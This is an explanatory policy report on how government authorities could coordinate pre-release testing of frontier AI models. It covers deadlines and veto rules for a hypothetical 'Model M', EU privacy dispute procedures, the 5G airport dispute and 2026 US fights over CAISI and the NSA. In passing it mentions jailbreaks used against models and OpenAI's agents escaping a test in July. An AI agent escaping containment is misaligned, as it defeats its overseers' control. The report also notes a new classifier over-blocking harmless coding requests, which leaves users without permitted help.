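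The government seems to have its strongest case for the messages. It told Protect Democracy that the names came from customer lists companies had submitted in confidence. A list of trusted partners would also show hackers where to look for a powerful model before its release.

Its case for withholding every word of the framework is harder to accept. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and in August a White House official defended keeping even unclassified material private. The government may have classified the framework later, or part of it may have been classified all along. But American law generally requires agencies to release any part of a document that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. The seven-page framework presumably includes some harmless sentences, such as those explaining how a developer applies for a review or how long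 officials may keep a model.

As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons among the documents it reviewed. If Protect Democracy contests those reasons, the judge can read the framework in private and decide whether any of it can be released. Even if the group wins completely, it will not get the benchmark or any model's results, because it did not ask for them.

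## Deadlines, and what happens when authorities disagree

The dispute over the American framework has lasted for months, but an inspection of Model M has only 30 days. Before the inspection starts, the authorities should agree on who will decide whether the release goes ahead if one of them is late or two of them disagree.

### A timetable for Model M

Suppose four authorities each need 10 days to test Model M. The cybersecurity agency looks for exploits, a government laboratory asks the biology questions, the data protection authority tries to extract personal data, and a judicial body grades mock rulings. Setting up access takes five days. If the authorities take turns, the last test ends on day 45, about two weeks after the release. If they all start together, the tests end on day 15, and reconciling the findings takes another five days, until day 20.

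| Plan | Tests end | Findings reconciled | Days left before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at a time | Day 45 | Day 50 | None |
| Two at a time | Day 25 | Day 30 | None |
| All four at once | Day 15 | Day 20 | 10 |

Testing two at a time just fits into Model M's 30 days, but it leaves the developer no time to fix anything. Even the fastest plan relies on weekend work. The 30 days include only about 21 working days, so under that plan, testers who kept office hours would finish reconciling their findings about a day before the release.

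Parallel testing needs more staff. Suppose each test takes five specialists and two engineers to run the model. If the authorities take turns, the same two engineers can serve all four teams, so 22 people can do all the work. Parallel testing needs 28 people, all free in the same 10 days. Scheduling them may be harder than paying the extra salaries, since the biologists have other jobs.

It also means that as many as 28 people would be using the model on the same day instead of seven, which gives a thief more accounts to steal. If the developer offers a fixed amount of computing power, each team gets only a quarter of it and might miss a dangerous ability. The authorities should therefore agree on the computing budget before they agree on the dates.

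Teams that test in parallel also have less chance to learn from each other. If they tested one after another, the biologists could start with a jailbreak that the cyber testers had already found. When both teams test at once, the biologists need to hear about it the same day, while they still have time to use it.

### When one authority is late

If each of the four authorities has a 90% chance of finishing on time, and their delays are independent, the chance that all four finish on time is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. About one inspection in three would therefore miss its deadline. For all four to finish on time in 90% of inspections, each authority would have to be on time about 97.4% of the time.

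Real delays are often linked. If the only cause of lateness were the developer handing over the model late, all four authorities would be late together, and the overall figure would be 90%. The figure for Model M is probably between 66% and 90%. When the developer causes a delay, it should bear the lost days through a later release. When an authority causes its own delay, the others need a rule for continuing without it.

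If an authority misses its deadline, letting the release proceed by default would reward a developer for answering questions slowly, but holding it by default would mean an understaffed authority could block it unintentionally. A reasonable compromise is for the late authority to report what it has on day 15 and name the tests it did not finish. The panel can then ask for a short extension if the missing tests concern a severe danger, such as help with a pathogen, and otherwise let the authority finish after release.

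### Who can hold the release

The simplest rule that looks safe is to let any authority block a release. Suppose each of four authorities raises a false alarm about a safe model 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that none does is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so the panel would hold a safe model about 19% of the time. A developer releasing five safe models a year could expect about one to be held.

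A majority vote almost eliminates this problem, but the panel would then hardly ever hold a dangerous model. If three of the four authorities must vote to hold the release, they will wrongly hold a safe model about once in 2,000 inspections. Now suppose Model M can help someone make a pathogen, and the laboratory detects this 80% of the time. The other three authorities have tested only for exploits, addresses and mock rulings and found nothing alarming, so each votes for release unless it happens to raise a false alarm. The panel would hold the dangerous model only 0.6% of the time. Requiring just two votes would raise this to 12%, which is still far too low.

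If the other members defer to the biologists, the biologists have a veto in practice, and it would be better to write that veto into the rules.

Limiting each authority's veto to its own domain keeps the biologists' warning effective, but four authorities still have four chances to raise a false alarm. Limiting the remedy as well makes a false alarm less likely to block the whole release. If the judicial body is worried about Model M's drafting, it can keep the model out of the courts without delaying anyone else. The data protection authority can usually ask for a filter and a cleaned dataset. Only the cybersecurity agency and the laboratory would then need a veto over the whole release. If each has a 5% chance of blocking it by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is about 10%.

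| Rule | Holds a safe model | Holds a model with dangerous biology skills |
|---|---|---|
| Any authority can block | 19% | 83% |
| Three of four must agree | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| Veto in own domain, with a matching remedy | 10% | 81% |

A domain veto needs clear boundaries. Model M's knowledge of code might let it rebuild a biological design tool, and the cybersecurity agency and the laboratory could each think the other was handling the risk. Where domains overlap, either authority should be able to ask for a hold.

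The panel could reduce false alarms further by having a second team check each alarm. Suppose the team confirms one false alarm in five and nine real alarms in ten. The panel would hold a safe model only 2% of the time, but it would hold the biologically dangerous one 72% of the time instead of 81%. If one model in 20 is dangerous in this way, the panel would let through one extra dangerous model for every 17 needless holds the check prevents. That tradeoff seems bad for pathogens, though it might be good for less severe risks. For the worst dangers, the second team should look for a specific mistake, such as a wrongly marked answer, and the alarm should stand unless the team finds one.

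### How European privacy regulators settle a dispute

Under the GDPR, when a case affects people in several EU countries, the authority in the country of the company's main EU establishment takes the lead and acts as the company's main contact. Authorities in the other affected countries remain the contact for the people who live there, as the EDPB's *Article 65 FAQ* (2020) explains. Article 60, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VII*, requires all these authorities to exchange relevant information and try to reach a consensus.

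If they cannot agree, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The lead authority sends the others a draft decision, and they have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned" objection.
2. If the lead accepts an objection, it sends a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond. If it rejects the objection, it must refer the dispute to the EDPB.
3. Under Article 65, the EDPB has a month to make a binding decision by a two-thirds majority, or two months if the case is complex.
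4. If it misses that deadline, it has two more weeks and needs only a simple majority. The chair breaks a tie.
5. The lead authority then has a month to adopt a final decision that follows the EDPB's.

Lowering the required majority in step 4 is clever because a minority can then delay a decision but not prevent one. The EDPB's *What is the purpose of the dispute resolution mechanism of Art. 65.1* adds that the same mechanism settles disputes over which authority should lead.

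The EDPB can safely decide by vote because its members all enforce the same law. If 20 privacy regulators outvote a 21st on whether a company had a legal basis for using its data, the majority is as qualified as the minority. On Model M's panel, however, three members could outvote the only one with any knowledge of biology.

The procedure is also far too slow for a release decision. When the lead rejects an objection in a complex case, steps 1, 3, 4 and 5 can take more than four months, about as long as two American regulators spent arguing over Washington Mutual's rating. Before any of this begins, the lead must finish its investigation and write the draft. Article 66 lets an authority act without waiting for the others if it thinks people's rights need urgent protection. It can then impose provisional measures in its own country for up to three months.

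### Consulting a regulator with a different job

Articles 60 and 65 apply only between privacy regulators, but a regulator with a different job may also have to interpret privacy law, as happened in Germany. In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Facebook from combining users' accounts with data from other websites and apps without the users' consent. It found that Facebook was abusing its dominant position, partly because its handling of data did not comply with the GDPR. Facebook's owner, Meta, challenged the decision, and a German court asked whether a competition authority could find a breach of the GDPR.

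The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, July 2023) that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs to do so to establish an abuse of dominance. But the authority must first check whether a privacy regulator or the Court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it cannot contradict that ruling, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.

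If there is no ruling, or its scope is unclear, or the privacy regulator is still investigating, the competition authority must consult that regulator and may have to wait for it. The regulator must reply within a reasonable time. If it does not, or if it has no objection, the competition authority can continue, according to the operative part published by the EU's fundamental rights agency (*CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*).

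The Bundeskartellamt seems to have done this properly. In October and November 2018 it contacted the federal privacy commissioner, Hamburg's privacy regulator and the Irish Data Protection Commission. They confirmed that they were not investigating similar facts, and they did not object.

The GDPR contains no rule on consulting competition authorities. The Court derived one from the EU treaties' general duty of sincere cooperation, which is why it could not say exactly how long a "reasonable" time is. The judgment also does not directly govern a dispute between the AI Office and a data protection authority over Model M, although the same general duty would make it hard for either to ignore the other.

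The rule would suit Model M's panel well because it gives the specialist authority the final say on its own law but doesn't let it hold up the others by failing to reply. Suppose the cybersecurity agency discovers that Model M repeats customer records from a hacked database. It could ask the data protection authority whether keeping those records in the training set was lawful, and continue working on the security problem while it waits. Because the panel has only 30 days, it should replace "reasonable" with a fixed deadline, perhaps two working days for a first reply.

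### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI's ChatGPT suffered a data breach. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order that temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI did not yet have a recognised establishment in the EU, so the Garante had no lead authority to wait for.

After OpenAI offered to cooperate, the Garante agreed on 11 April to suspend the ban and ordered a list of changes, including a public information campaign. ThePrint reported that the service returned after OpenAI addressed several of the Garante's concerns, including users' right to refuse the use of their data for training. A single national authority had obtained changes from a leading AI developer within weeks.

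On 13 April the members of the EDPB set up a task force to share information about possible action against OpenAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Established EDPB ChatGPT TaskForce regarding potential enforcement actions*. Several authorities also opened their own proceedings. OpenAI had meanwhile created an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish regulator formally recognised as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. Other authorities then passed their files to the Irish regulator, which later that year asked the EDPB the question that led to Opinion 28/2024.

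The Garante sent Ireland only the violations it considered ongoing. It kept those it considered finished, and on 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not reported the data breach to it, had not shown a legal basis for training its models, and had no system for checking users' ages. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period.

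On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. It held that the Garante lost its power over the case when Ireland became the lead authority, even though the Garante had lawfully opened proceedings about three weeks earlier. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company sets up its main EU establishment before a final decision.

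The court had sensible reasons for wanting a simple rule. Anyone can look up the date of a decision, but the Garante's distinction between finished and continuing breaches would have required a court to study the breaches before deciding which authority had power over them. The distinction might also have left one company facing two authorities over parts of the same conduct, as OpenAI did.

The objection is that the rule may leave no authority in charge. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, argues that the Irish regulator probably has no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If so, Italy lost jurisdiction over the case without Ireland gaining it. The article gives DeepSeek as the next possible example. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek separately because it has no EU establishment. On the court's reasoning,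 it could end every pending case by opening an establishment just before the first fine.

This seems a serious flaw, although nobody has yet tested whether Ireland could act. The Italian case is poor evidence that companies move to escape fines, because OpenAI created its Irish subsidiary six days before the ban. But the rule would reward a company that did move for that reason. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final GDPR enforcement decision on generative AI in Europe, so one ruling on competence left Europe with none. When the ruling came out, the Garante could still appeal it.

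The urgent ban took ten days and changed the product. The fine came 19 months after the ban, and the court annulled it 16 months later. An authority with doubts about Model M should therefore use its urgent powers early and check that it will still have power over the case when it makes its final decision. The authorities could also agree that whoever starts a test finishes it, even if the developer moves its headquarters on day 12. This agreement could not override the GDPR, but it would preserve the evidence for whichever authority took over.

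### The 5G dispute near American airports

European privacy regulators at least share a legal standard. In the United States, two agencies judged the danger of new 5G signals near airports by different standards and had no agreed way to choose between those standards.

The 5G signals used radio frequencies called the C-band, close to those of radar altimeters, which measure an aircraft's height above the ground. Pilots landing in fog may depend on them. If an altimeter cannot filter out a strong 5G signal nearby, it may give a wrong reading or none.

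The FCC opened part of the C-band to 5G in 2020. After a long technical review, it concluded that its rules adequately protected against harmful interference, and phone companies then paid over $80 billion for licences, according to the American Action Forum's *Interagency Challenges to Allocating 5G Spectrum*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, was not convinced. Its parent, the Transportation Department, had already set out the safety concerns in a December 2020 letter.

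Both sides had evidence. A study partly funded by the FAA had tested altimeters against 5G signals, but T-Mobile argued that it did not show that harmful interference was likely in reasonable scenarios. FAA officials replied that safety equipment must also work in the worst conditions the rules allow. According to GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2024), they explained that a phone company may accept a 1% chance of briefly losing coverage, but a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident in a low-visibility landing is unacceptable. At an airport with 100 such landings a week, that would mean about one crash a week.

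More measurements alone could not have settled the dispute, because the sides disagreed about which conditions to measure and how much risk to accept. But a lack of data made the dispute worse. Companies withheld some technical details for commercial reasons, and government users withheld others for national security. Next TV's *Lawmakers Lay Into Agencies, Telecoms Over C-Band Aviation Interference Issues* reports that FAA head Steve Dickson told Congress the phone companies' data had come late partly because they had never had to produce it for the government before and did not understand what the FAA needed.

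ITIF's *New Report Urges Reform of Spectrum Allocation Process Following C-Band Spat* (2023) recounts how the dispute peaked in January 2022. AT&T and Verizon, which had already postponed their launch from December 2021, went ahead in most places but held back near airports. During 2022 the FAA and the phone companies agreed on limits, including lower power, until airlines could replace their altimeters or fit filters. After 30 June 2023, the FAA barred airliners without suitable equipment from some kinds of landing.

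About 5,300 aircraft at American airlines needed altimeter upgrades. Airlines had completed most of the upgrades by the end of September 2023, more than three years after the FCC's decision. For much of that time, the phone companies could not make full use of frequencies they had paid for, and the airlines had to take aircraft out of service for the work.

The outcome does not prove which agency was right about the danger, because the companies reduced their signals and the airlines changed their equipment before anyone ran the original plan at full strength. But leaving the altimeter problem unresolved until after the auction was expensive. If the agencies had agreed on it beforehand, bidders would have known about the limits and airlines could have started the upgrades sooner. In June 2021, months before the planned launch, GAO found that the agencies managing radio frequencies had no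 clear process for resolving disagreements.

Model M's inspectors could easily repeat this mistake. The cybersecurity agency might test the model without safeguards, as an attacker who had stolen the weights would use it, while an economics ministry tested only the finished product with every classifier running. The agency would report that Model M broke into 30% of the test networks, the ministry would report that it broke into none, and both could be correct. The panel's written agreement should therefore state the conditions each authority will assume, and the panel should decide which conditions matter for the release.

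### Model M's last ten days

With parallel testing, the panel has from day 20 to day 30 to settle any disagreement. It could divide the time like this.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 | An authority that wants a hold gives its reasons, the evidence and the smallest remedy it would accept |
| 22 | The other authorities and the developer reply; the panel treats silence as no objection |
| 23–26 | A second team checks the disputed result while the developer works on a fix |
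| 27 | The authority responsible for that domain confirms, narrows or drops its request |
| 28 | Anyone who still disagrees appeals to an official whom the government named before the inspection |
| 29 | The official decides and gives written reasons |

The official should not be able to declare a technical finding false. If the laboratory says that Model M helps with a pathogen, the official can decide that a limited release is safe enough, but should have to say so openly. Naming the official in advance makes the case less likely to go to someone who has already taken a side, as the U.S. Steel purchase did when CFIUS could not agree.

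The panel also needs a default in case the official does not decide by day 29. For a severe danger, the hold should stand for two weeks and then lapse unless the authority produces new evidence or the official renews it. This limits the delay for a safe model to two weeks, unless someone takes responsibility for extending the hold. For a lesser problem, such as a few leaked addresses, the release should go ahead with the filter the data protection authority asked for.

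Where nobody has the legal power to hold a release, the panel's contract with the developer should include this timetable. The developer should sign the contract before day 1, when it does not yet know which authority will object.

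## The American dispute of 2026 over who tests models

American officials spent much of 2026 arguing about who should test frontier AI models. Commerce Department officials wanted CAISI to keep doing it, while national security aides wanted a larger role for the intelligence agencies. Some of President Trump's advisers and allies doubted that the government should review models before release at all. Many of the people who described the dispute to reporters did so anonymously, so some episodes are much better established than others.

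### Early trouble at the Pentagon and CAISI

Before the argument over testing became public, the Defense Department had fallen out with Anthropic over contract terms that restricted the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department gave the company until 27 February to drop the limits, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Anthropic refused, and the department declared it a "supply chain risk". A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). In August a court ruled that the label had to be removed, though a related case was still pending, CNN's Gold reported.

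Anthropic's quarrel with the Defense Department, which went to court, was about how the military could use a model. The NSA, which wanted to examine Anthropic's models, is part of that department, but this seems to have mattered less than one might expect. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported that by late April the NSA was using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shared with only about 40 organisations. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that other agencies had started testing it too.

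CAISI kept losing directors. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

### The deleted announcement

On 5 May CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In the same announcement it called itself "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing commercial AI, a role NIST said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had directed it to take. Lutnick could give CAISI that role within Commerce, but he had no authority to make the NSA or the Treasury respect it.

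CAISI took the page down three days later. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the site showed an error message on Monday 11 May. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters. Gold's unnamed sources said the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an order Trump planned to sign. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, nobody told CAISI's staff why. Both accounts could be true if only senior officials knew the reason. The agreements seem to have survived, since in August Gold still described them as existing.

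The rival plan became public on the day Reuters looked for the page. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, a Washington Post article by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, reported a sharp split over giving intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models. The Office of the National Cyber Director had proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, and Commerce officials opposed it.

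Officials also disagreed about whether testing should stay voluntary. A source told the Post that some people in the intelligence agencies thought it should be mandatory, in a passage reproduced by MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026). A week earlier Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had suggested testing models much as the FDA tests drugs. Within hours the White House chief of staff publicly replied that the president was not in the business of picking winners and losers.

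### The case for each side

Supporters of the intelligence agencies had a strong argument based on the agencies' skill. Mythos had found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web. The NSA has the skill to judge such results and the secure buildings to store them, which matters because any hostile government would value a list of unpatched flaws. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA access to the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

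Himes wanted Commerce to have a role as well. The NSA can have early access to a model without running the government's tests. A good reason to separate the two is that the NSA breaks into foreign networks, so it may want to keep some of the software flaws a model finds for its own use. A civilian tester would have less reason to delay telling the software's owner.

Commerce's defenders argued that CAISI had already built a robust testing system and hired experts with advanced degrees. They warned that companies would end their voluntary cooperation if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. Some of Gold's sources added that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate testing.

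The NSA's access to Mythos counts against the prediction about companies. Anthropic worked with the NSA even while fighting the Pentagon in court, so it is not obvious which developer would refuse. But this is one case, and Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to look helpful. The warning about other countries is harder to dismiss, because a European authority that received the NSA's summary of Model M would reasonably wonder what the NSA had left out.

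Britain uses intelligence expertise but leaves a civilian body in charge. For example, UK AISI consulted GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre on the Zero Energy test.

### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

On 21 May, Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, hours before he was due to sign it with technology executives present. He worried that the order could weaken America's edge, according to PBS News' *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* (2026). Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Trump had spoken since the previous evening with his former AI adviser David Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

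Sacks had attended official briefings on the order that week and reportedly indicated he would not oppose its voluntary tests. He later told Trump that the tests would work as a licensing scheme in practice, and that a future administration might make them mandatory, according to a Politico story cited by Fortune (2026). The worry was reasonable, but cancelling the order would not have protected companies from the government, because three weeks later Commerce restricted two of Anthropic's models without using the order.

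Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It cut the government's access period from 90 days to 30, and Sacks then dropped his opposition, according to the Brennan Center. An industry source had told Axios that companies didn't know whether they could share a model with allied governments for testing during the American review, and the shorter period made this problem less serious.

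The signed order does not mention CAISI. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) quoted Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer, as saying people would ask whether the administration was reducing the centre's role or redefining it. The Next Web had reported that the May draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate. If so, CAISI lost the proposed mandate in under two weeks. The Next Web's account does not fit easily with Gold's report that the White House had already seen CAISI's announcement as a conflict with the order.

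At about the same time, a White House national security directive required agencies to create a partnership with frontier developers by October, and its work was to include joint red-teaming. Model M's developer might therefore have received testing requests from CAISI, from the agencies named in the order and from this partnership.

### The National Cyber Director's limited power

Congress created the National Cyber Director's office in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy across the government, and the office has 85 staff. Sean Cairncross, its director since August 2025, told senators before his confirmation that he had no technical background in the field.

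Frazier (2026) argues in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* that the office has many responsibilities but few powers of its own, so the director's influence depends heavily on the president's confidence. The cancelled signing supports this view. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly pushed for the order, partly because he thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. Trump then postponed it without warning either of them.

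Although Cairncross could not keep the order on schedule, he had more influence over CAISI, a small agency. His office had proposed the rival centre, and in June he was one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing, according to the Wall Street Journal.

Frazier wants Congress to give the director "primary responsibility" for national cyber strategy, using the US trade representative as a model. Congress created that job's predecessor in 1962 because it did not want foreign policy to steer trade negotiations, and later laws strengthened the position. A similar law would clarify who settles disputes between the NSA and CISA. It would help much less with biology, and it would give more power to a White House office that critics already consider too close to politics.

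Cairncross defended the administration's loose arrangements at a security conference in August, saying that a regulatory regime would harm the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). This is a decent argument against writing detailed test questions into law, but the law could still settle who tests, because a new model doesn't make that decision out of date.

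### CAISI stops publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. The instruction came as officials worried that models like Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

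Gold later reported a broader restriction that barred CAISI from communicating with the public and from attending meetings with other agencies. The ban on meetings could do more damage than the halt to publication. If CAISI found that Model M could help with a pathogen, it could warn the health agencies without publishing the result, but it would have to be able to talk to them. Gold's account does not make clear how long the ban lasted or whether it covered CAISI's own TRAINS Taskforce.

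Senator Budd's June letter cites the Journal as its source, so it is not independent evidence of the instruction. The best confirmation is that CAISI stopped publishing reports. It published an evaluation of a DeepSeek model on 1 May, but by August members of Congress were asking why its reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press found that they had not resumed.

Concern about cyberattacks and weapons does not explain a halt to all public reports, including those on Chinese models such as DeepSeek's.

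### Commerce restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, the day of the Journal's report. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received the government's directive to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

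Anthropic said the letter did not specify the government's concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. It reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had identified a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The Brennan Center reported that another company had apparently tipped off the government.

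Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government may have known more than it told the company. But outsiders had no official version to compare with Anthropic's, because the government had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* analysed it.

The timing made the decision look improvised. Commerce acted ten days after Trump signed the order and 50 days before the agencies' 1 August deadline for creating the order's testing process. It used a power that the order did not mention.

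On 30 June Commerce withdrew the licence requirement in a letter quoted in Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Lutnick confirmed the change publicly, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier, which also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

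If CAISI thought so highly of the old safeguards, its findings seem unlikely to have prompted the restriction. CAISI may have tested them only afterwards, or Commerce may have given more weight to other evidence. Because CAISI's public reports had been halted, readers had to rely on Anthropic's account of what CAISI thought of the company's product.

In the same period, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI objected that this approach was not sustainable and later released the model widely.

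There is no good evidence that Commerce was punishing Anthropic for its fight with the Pentagon, as some suspected, though a political motive remains possible. Allies of the administration denied it. Commerce is a separate department from the Pentagon, it lifted the restriction in less than three weeks, and OpenAI faced limits too, though it did not have the same feud.

### The September accord and the task force

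On 29 September Trump met the leaders of AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord that Trump described as "tremendous self-policing". Microsoft, which had a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign the accord.

Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred term for AI, which Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would lead. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

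Semafor's Ashley Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for its work. That period ends around 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. Its work therefore includes biology, although the June order covered only cyber risk. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the task force also told developers to report incidents.

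Clayton's appointment gave the intelligence director a leading role in AI policy, part of what the National Cyber Director's office had wanted in May. The task force has so far announced a report and some deadlines for companies, but no testing centre.

### CAISI moves closer to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from CAISI, by then called CAISSI, to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce and said CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

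This was more complicated than a White House takeover. A senior Commerce official told The Information that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre jointly with him. In November the Associated Press reported a looser arrangement, in which the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

Supporters of placing CAISSI near the president hoped that this would bring it standing and money. There is some evidence that it gained standing. In October, Reuters described CAISSI as having a role in the government's framework for testing models before release, whereas the June order had left it out. But CAISSI may have gained that role before the move, and by November there was no sign of the money.

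An informal reporting line is also harder to audit than a formal one. If a White House official asked CAISSI to soften its report on Model M, an auditor could look for a written instruction under a formal arrangement, but under an informal one the official might have made the request by phone.

### December deadlines for outside auditors

The September accord contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December, after the task force met the six companies, the White House published dates. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance.

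The pledges remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet examined anything. The companies will also hire the auditors, which gives an auditor a reason not to upset the client.

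The auditors could still be useful, because a developer may show a firm under contract records that it would not voluntarily give the government. For Model M, an auditor might check how the company stores the model's weights while government testers look for exploits.

### How much depends on unnamed sources

The table separates what officials, companies or visible records have established from what only unnamed people have described.

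| Episode | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted announcement | The page disappeared | The White House asked for this, and its reason |
| Centre under the intelligence director | No official announcement | The proposal and Commerce's opposition |
| Cancelled signing | Trump disliked parts of the text | The phone calls and what Sacks said |
| Halt to publication | CAISI's public reports stopped | The instruction, and the ban on meetings |
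| Export restriction | The directive, and the letter ending it | The tip from another company |
| CAISSI and the White House | No public announcement of a transfer | The planned move and informal reporting |
| Auditors | The White House published the deadlines | Nothing important |

Several news organisations reported similar stories, which makes the stories more believable, but the organisations may have spoken to the same few people. The sources also had their own interests. A Commerce official would want the deleted page to look like interference, while a White House official would want the October move to look like a solution to poor coordination. The accounts are probably more reliable about what happened than about why it happened.

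In its public answer, the White House said many agencies were contributing to a "whole-of-government effort", but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction to stop publishing.

### Delay, weakening and harm

The documented delays were fairly short. Trump signed the order 12 days after the cancelled ceremony, which pushed back the agencies' 60-day deadlines by the same amount. Users lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Officials had been discussing the order before May, and it might have come sooner if they had agreed, but nobody can say how much sooner.

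The weakening is better documented, and it lasted longer. The public went without CAISI's reports for about five months or more, CAISI lost two directors within the year, and the access period shrank by two-thirds. The dispute between Commerce and the intelligence agencies did not cause all of this. Trump shortened the access period after objections that it would slow the industry, and Sacks would presumably have disliked a 90-day review whichever agency ran it.

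Harm from dangerous models is only inferred. Gold's article places the deleted announcement next to the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test in July, but OpenAI was running that test itself. CAISI's agreements covered models that developers chose to share, and nothing suggests that CAISI would have been watching the test.

CAISSI is also not known to have altered any report under political pressure, but it has stopped publishing, so outsiders would have had very little chance of noticing if it had. None of the five developers with testing agreements has publicly withdrawn, so there is no visible sign of the predicted loss of trust among companies.

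### What failed each time, and what might have prevented it

CAISI announced its agreements before the White House had decided who would be the industry's main contact. A written agreement between the agencies, like the draft for Model M's panel, would have forced them to discuss that choice before 5 May. Creating a specialised AI office would not have helped, because CAISI already was one but had no law giving it the job. The Brennan Center points out that only Congress can establish and fund an independent testing authority.

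The failure on 21 May was in collecting objections. Sacks apparently accepted the voluntary tests at the briefings, then opposed them in private when Bessent and Cairncross could no longer respond. A deadline for objections would help with agencies, but it can't stop someone from phoning the president with an objection after it passes. If a statute had already established the testing, cancelling the ceremony would have delayed only changes to the testing.

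The halt to publication was a failure at the reporting stage. A lead agency or a joint panel would have been just as vulnerable to such an order, since the president's staff can instruct the NSA, CISA and Commerce alike. If the NSA had run the tests, there would probably have been even fewer public reports. A legal duty to publish a summary would have made the halt much harder to order.

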